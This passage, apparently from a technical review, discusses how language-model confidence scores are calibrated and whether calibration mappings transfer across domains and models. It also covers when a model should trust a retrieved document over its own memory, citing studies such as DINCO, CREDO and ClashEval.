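|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 55% | 20% | 50% |

Isotonic regression gives both models the same corrected scores, and the two corrections would do equally well on a test of correctness. Yet stated confidence predicts Model C's choices fairly well and Model D's not at all. The correction also merges Model C's top two levels, which lowers the AUROC for following from 0.77 to 0.70, even though the calibration error drops to zero. Better calibration therefore doesn't show whether the score ever predicted following, or whether it still does.

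Expected accuracy may still help explain some of the switching in document experiments, because the model answers each question a second time. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues predicted whether Qwen3-8B would solve each problem at least once in 64 attempts. Predictions based on the known correctness of one earlier response had a mean squared error of 0.154. Using a probe trained on expected accuracy reduced the error to 0.013.

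The same logic applies to a second answer given after reading a document. If a model is right in 60% of its samples for a question, 40% of its right answers will turn wrong when it answers again, even with nothing new to read. A score fitted to expected accuracy could predict this rate of switching, and an experimenter could subtract it from the observed rate. The remainder would be closer to the effect of the document.

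### Comparing confidence across rival answers

A mapping that uses only an answer's stated confidence gives the same score to any two answers stated with equal confidence. DINCO, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares a model's confidence across rival answers, so it can change how answers rank.

In the simplest comparison of this kind, the model rates each candidate separately, and the rating of its own answer is divided by the total. Suppose a model answers Trikonis, rating him at 90% and Nutter at 80%. They can't both be the director, so the ratings should add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 170%, and Trikonis's share is 90/170, or 53%. On another question, the model rates its own answer at 80% and the only rival at 10%, which gives a share of 89%. This answer now ranks above Trikonis, although its stated confidence was lower.

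The rival ratings add information where stated confidence is least able to separate right answers from wrong ones. In Kim and Kang's test, models gave a right answer and a plausible wrong one the same confidence in 46% of pairs. Dividing each rating by the pair's total would turn every such tie into 50%, however high the original ratings were.

The division can also produce misleading shares. If a model rates both candidates at 10%, each gets a share of 50%, although the right answer is probably a name that wasn't listed. Dividing only when the total exceeds 100% avoids this. Two wordings of one answer, such as "New York" and "New York City", would also count as separate candidates and wrongly lower each other's share.

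For context-following, the rival that matters most is the answer in the document. The earlier benchmark assumed that a model spreads its remaining probability evenly over all the other answers. If it instead gives the document's answer a probability of q before reading, the odds become

odds for the document's answer over the memory answer = (q/p) × r(K − 1)/(1 − r)

Suppose a model answers a four-option question from memory with 60% confidence, then sees a document that is right 70% of the time and gives a different answer. If the model had initially given the document's answer a 30% chance, the odds of that answer over its own are now 3.5 to 1, and it should follow the document. At an initial 2%, the odds are 0.23 to 1, and it should keep its own answer. Remapping the 60% alone cannot separate these cases, because it is the same in both.

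Models may already respond to this difference to some extent, since the models in *ClashEval* rejected altered values more often when those values were further from the truth. An experimenter could check this by asking for the model's confidence in both answers before showing it the document, then comparing how well the single rating and the share predict which answer the model gives afterwards.

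## Whether a mapping fitted in one domain works in another

The standard mappings need labelled answers, whereas comparing an answer's rating with those of alternative answers does not. Engineers often have labels for one kind of question while their users ask another. A mapping fitted on film trivia can fail on drug dosages if the model is right less often there, uses certainty words and numbers differently, or expresses confidence that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

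### A change in how often the model is right

Suppose a model gets 70% of film questions right but only 40% of local history questions. These shares are its *base rates*. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is right are

P(right | s) / P(wrong | s) = [P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] × [b / (1 − b)]

where b is the base rate. Now suppose that right answers get the same spread of scores in both domains, and so do wrong ones. The first bracket then stays the same, and only the second changes, from 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 to 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. In log-odds, that is a fall from 0.85 to −0.41, or 1.25. Every corrected score has to fall by this amount:

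logit(new score) = logit(old score) + logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate)

An answer corrected to 0.80 on film questions has odds of 4. Multiplying those odds by 0.67/2.33 gives 1.14, so the score on history questions should be 0.53. Without this adjustment, the mapping would assign 80% confidence to answers that are right 53% of the time.

The adjustment needs only the new base rate, which an engineer can estimate from a sample of labelled answers, but the estimate has to be fairly precise. If 40 of 100 labelled answers are right, the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 50%, which would put the adjusted score between 0.42 and 0.63.

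A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean the scores need adjusting. Suppose 80% of the film answers have a corrected score of 0.80 and the rest have 0.30, so accuracy is 70%. If the model is less sure about history and only 20% of its history answers get the higher score, accuracy falls to 40%, but both scores are still right. Subtracting 1.25 from the log-odds would then make them too low. An engineer can distinguish this case from a change in the base rate alone without labels, because 69% of the history answers would still have the higher score if only the base rate had changed.

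### A change in wording or in ranking

A model can also express the same certainty differently in a new setting. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models, now one or two generations old, different roles and asked them the same 250 trivia questions in each. One role was an employee trying to impress a boss, and another was a suspect trying to satisfy an interrogator. In the neutral setting, most models expressed their certainty in words or in numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

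Calibration also varied widely between roles, and the calibration error reached 44% across the tests. The questions were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the variation, although some roles may have changed the answers as well as the confidence. A mapping fitted in a neutral chat could therefore fail on the same model and the same questions when a system prompt tells the model it has a boss.

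A single model's calibration also differed widely between exam subjects, with 100 questions tested from each. Difficulty varies between subjects too, so this result mixes changes in wording with changes in the base rate. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that models pick up habits from text about each subject. For example, "100%" is very common in newspaper articles, while "50%" is more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Certainty words that are frequent in such texts also tended to be frequent in the models' answers (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.33 to 0.53). The models' makers don't publish their training data, so the link to training is a guess.

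*Consistent but Miscalibrated* removes difficulty as a factor. Each of its nine models received 100 probabilities from a simulated forecast and chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The same simulated forecasts were used for floods, cancer, drug reactions, a bet, restaurants and the northern lights. Neither the stakes nor the number of people affected predicted the direction of the topic effect described earlier. An engineer therefore can't base a correction for cancer on one for floods just because both are serious.

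Stating the forecast's most likely value in the prompt made the models' calibration vary less across topics but did not improve it overall. The topic hardly affected GPT-5.4, and its phrases were off by an average of only 0.08 from the probabilities that experts attach to them, so a single conversion table might be enough for it.

A new mapping can correct a model that simply states 95% wherever it used to state 85%, but it can't restore a lost ranking. Suppose that answers stated at 90% and 60% are right 85% and 40% of the time on film questions, but both are right 50% of the time on dosage questions. On dosages, a mapping fitted on the film questions is then too high for the first group and too low for the second, and no single shift in log-odds corrects both. The best any mapping can do there is assign 50% to every answer.

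### From easy mathematics to hard, and back

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted mappings on one set of mathematics problems and applied them unchanged to another. The two sets were GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and GSMHard, which is more difficult. The score was the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B assigned to the tokens in its final answer. The table gives the ECE after isotonic regression.

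| Model and problems tested | Accuracy | No mapping | Mapping from the same model and problems | Mapping from the same model, other problems | Mapping from the other model, same problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 82% | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.355 | 0.624 |
| Llama, GSMHard | 35% | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.413 | 0.095 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 94% | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.304 | 0.062 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | 70% | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.264 | 0.113 |

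Mappings fitted on the easier problems, GSM8K, improved calibration on the harder ones, GSMHard, though much less than mappings fitted on GSMHard itself. Mappings fitted on GSMHard made calibration on GSM8K much worse. Both models were overconfident on both sets, but far more so on GSMHard. A mapping fitted on GSM8K therefore lowers confidence too little on GSMHard, while one fitted on GSMHard lowers it so much on GSM8K that mild overconfidence becomes severe underconfidence.

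The change in base rate could account for most of this. Llama's accuracy rises from 35% on GSMHard to 82% on GSM8K, so the formula above would add 2.16 to the log-odds of every score. If the GSMHard mapping left Llama's scores on GSM8K too low throughout, they averaged about 47%. Adding 2.16 would raise a score of 47% to 88%, much closer to Llama's accuracy of 82%. This is only a rough check on an average, and Ma and colleagues did not try the adjustment.

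Applying Qwen's GSM8K mapping to Llama's scores produced the worst result in the table, an ECE of 0.624. The largest gap in any bin was also 0.624, so every answer must have landed in the same bin. These numbers are consistent with the mapping giving all of Llama's answers a score of about 20%. Qwen's scores were almost all close to 100%, so the lower part of its mapping was probably fitted to very few examples, and Llama's slightly lower scores seem to have fallen in that part.

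The same mapping *reduced* Llama's ECE on GSMHard, from 0.622 to 0.150. A score of 20% for every answer is 62 points too low when the model is right 82% of the time, but only 15 points too low when it is right 35% of the time. The mapped scores no longer helped identify which answers were right, so the lower ECE does not show that the mapping transferred successfully.

Temperature scaling failed in a similar way. Qwen's mapping from GSM8K used a temperature of 3.90, while Llama's own used 1.82. With Qwen's temperature, Llama's ECE on GSM8K was 0.824, the same as its accuracy, so its corrected scores must have been close to zero. When applied to token probabilities, temperature scaling can spread the probability over the whole vocabulary and leave very little for the chosen token, although it can't move a single stated confidence from above 50% to below it.

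A small set of labelled examples from the new domain may avoid most of these problems. Ma and colleagues found that 50 were often enough to improve calibration substantially. Fewer were enough on GSMHard than on the easier datasets, because a small sample of easy problems contains hardly any confident mistakes. Qwen is 94% accurate on GSM8K, so 50 of its answers contain about three errors. The researchers suggest sampling errors more heavily, but the resulting mapping would then need its own base-rate adjustment.

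### Three question sets and three kinds of confidence

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* reports more encouraging results for five open models. The researchers used three datasets: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA. They fitted Platt scaling on one dataset and applied it to the other two. They started from three confidence signals: other models' ratings of how sure the answer sounded, the answer's token probability, and *semantic uncertainty*, here based on how many of 20 sampled answers shared its meaning. They measured ECE from how sure each answer sounded after the hedged rewriting described earlier.

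ECE fell, on average across the five models, for every signal and every pair of datasets. The averages below weight each pair equally.

| Confidence signal | Average ECE reduction, same dataset | Average ECE reduction, different dataset | Range across different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 40% | 26% | 12–47% |
| Token probability | 47% | 45% | 24–61% |
| Semantic uncertainty | 51% | 44% | 30–62% |

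Token probability and semantic uncertainty transferred equally well on average, and both did much better than wording, the signal closest to stated confidence. The paper concludes that semantic uncertainty transfers best, and it did have the best worst-case result, but token probability lost less of its same-dataset gain.

One reason every transfer helped is that the models were overconfident on all three datasets, so any mapping that lowered their confidence changed it in the right direction. Judged by wording, they were overconfident by 5 percentage points on MMLU, 28 on SQuAD and 36 on TruthfulQA. A mapping fitted to wording on MMLU therefore makes only a small correction, and it reduced ECE on TruthfulQA by only 12%, compared with 40% for a mapping fitted on TruthfulQA itself. None of these pairs applies a strong correction to a domain where the model is already well calibrated by the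 same signal, which is roughly what went wrong between GSMHard and GSM8K.

On SQuAD, how sure the wording sounded predicted correctness no better than guessing (AUROC 0.497). A mapping fitted on TruthfulQA, where the AUROC was 0.616, still reduced ECE on SQuAD by 47% because it lowered the average confidence score. A reader would have been less misled overall, but no better able to identify the wrong answers.

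Some mappings fitted on another dataset reduced ECE more than those fitted on the test dataset. With semantic uncertainty, for example, the TruthfulQA mapping reduced ECE on MMLU by 62%, while MMLU's own mapping reduced it by 50%. The paper's explanation is that a dataset with little overconfidence provides little information for fitting a mapping. This explains the token probability results on TruthfulQA less well. There, the SQuAD mapping reduced ECE by 61% and TruthfulQA's own by 42%, although overconfidence was similar on the two datasets (28 and 23 points).

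The rewriting step could be another cause. If the rewritten answers sound surer than the corrected scores, a mapping that lowers the scores too far will partly cancel that error. The local mappings may also have matched their test questions less closely than they appear to, because the researchers fitted them on the first 30% of each dataset. MMLU is usually ordered by subject, so if the researchers kept that order, they fitted the mapping on some subjects and tested it on others.

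### Training the confidence instead of mapping it

Training, unlike a mapping of the score alone, can make a model's confidence depend on the question and the reasoning. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* with a method called CREDO, which they tested on mathematics and code.

The model writes an answer and a short analysis of how sure it is, and then reaches a slot for its confidence. It doesn't write a number there. Two tokens reserved for the purpose, H and L, compete for the slot, and the confidence c is H's share of their combined probability:

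c = σ(z_H − z_L)

Here z_H and z_L are the two tokens' logits. Fan and colleagues train c toward a target that combines the correctness of this answer with the model's accuracy over a group of attempts at the same question. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

Reading confidence from probabilities also avoids the bunching of stated scores. Models trained to write a number used the equivalent of fewer than ten equally common values, even when training rewarded calibration, while CREDO's scores spread over the full range.

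Fan and colleagues compared the methods in and out of domain, and report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration across mathematics and code. That makes training a plausible alternative to refitting a mapping for each subject. But mathematics and code are similar in that both involve long reasoning and answers that a program can check. A model may find signs of error in its reasoning that it wouldn't have when recalling who directed an obscure film. The training also changes the answers, because it gives more weight to attempts whose outcome differs from the stated confidence, so a model trained this way may not treat a conflicting document as it did before.

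### Transferring a rule for relying on documents

The tests so far measured whether a score still matched correctness. On the earlier benchmark, however, a gate's choice between the memory answer and a document's answer depends only on the difference in log-odds between the document's reliability r and the memory answer's chance p of being right. Preserving calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving the gate's choices.

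Suppose a gate uses p = 0.80 for the model's own answer and r = 0.90 for the document, which gives odds of 2.25 in favor of the document. In a new domain both sources are less reliable, and the log-odds of each fall by 1.25, to p = 0.53 and r = 0.72. The gate's inputs are now badly calibrated, but the true odds are still 2.25, so it still chooses the right source. It may be wrong about whether to answer at all, because on a question with very many possible answers it would put the chance that the document is right at 64% when the true chance is 55%.

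Now suppose the model's own score of p = 0.70 is still perfectly calibrated in the new domain, but the documents there are right 60% of the time instead of 90%. The gate computes odds of 3.86 in favor of the document, when the true odds are 0.64. A calibration test on the memory answers would not detect this error.

Pham Van and Tran provide the most direct evidence on whether such a rule transfers. Their gate combines the classifier described earlier with the setting π, the share of documents that are right. They trained it on GRACE, a benchmark they built by pairing each question with a document made of facts from a knowledge graph. Some versions of each document contain the right fact, and others contain a wrong one.

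The adjustment worked well when the only change was the mix of right and wrong versions, which affects nothing but the base rate. With a Qwen model and π set to the true share of right documents, the system beat the best existing method by 21 to 26 points when 10%, 25% or 50% of the documents were right. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The lead disappeared as the share approached 100%, where following the document is already the best policy.

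They then applied the frozen system to *ClashEval*, where the documents are prose instead of graph facts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier assigned an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. Only 11.4% of the documents were right, compared with 25% in training. Entering the true share lowered the ECE only from 0.35 to 0.31, still well above the ECE of about 0.05 on GRACE.

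Adjusting the base rate wasn't enough because going from 49% to 18% requires a drop of 1.48 in log-odds. Changing π from 0.25 to 0.114 lowers the log-odds by only 0.95 for answers taken from documents and not at all for answers from memory. The rest of the error must come from a change in how the classifier's inputs relate to the right answer. The ECE was still lowest at the true value of π, so the adjustment went in the right direction, but it started from poorly calibrated scores.

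Because it was poorly calibrated, the system answered in cases where a calibrated one would have abstained. It scored −29.1, while GenRead, a method that ignores the document, scored −9.5 by abstaining on 62% of questions. But that comparison depends on nearly all the documents being wrong. On the unaltered documents, the system scored 53.9 points higher than GenRead. With Llama, the system also beat a plain reader of the document by 11 points, so a badly calibrated gate can still be better than no gate.

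An earlier version of the classifier shows how a learned rule can fail even when the model can produce the right answer. Its training questions asked for one missing fact, such as who advised someone, and an entity in the model's notes was often the answer, so the classifier learned to favor those entities. On Mintaka, a set of more complex questions, they were often only intermediate steps toward the answer. With the Qwen model, the classifier chose one of them on 493 questions and was right 14.6% of the time. In one case it answered "Mississippi River" to a question about an author who had piloted steamboats. Removing these entities from the candidates, without retraining, raised the score from 23.9 to 46.5.

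Adjusting for the base rate would not have revealed that error. Pham Van and Tran conclude that the classifier may need to be retrained or recalibrated on labelled examples of any new kind of question or document. Changing π can help more when the main problem is that the gate favours the wrong source. On yes/no questions about housing law, Qwen's answers from memory were wrong 60% of the time, and raising π from 0.25 to 0.99 improved the score from 2.0 to 8.8, not far below the plain reader's 11.4.

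There appears to be no published test of Shayegh and colleagues' recalibration of document certainty in a domain that wasn't used to design it. Unlike a mapping for a model's answers, the mapping described earlier for the labels a model reads can be fitted without right answers, so a change in the model's accuracy wouldn't affect it directly. It would fail if the model read "likely" or "60%" differently in a medical text than in a sports report. That is a real possibility, but the evidence above concerns the certainty that models express, not the certainty they read.

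*ClashEval*, one of the benchmarks Shayegh and colleagues report results on, covers six domains, so a test would be fairly simple. An experimenter could fit the label mapping on five domains, relabel the documents in the sixth, and count how often the model's choice between its memory answer and the document's answer improved. Repeating this with each domain left out in turn would show whether one mapping is enough or each domain needs its own.
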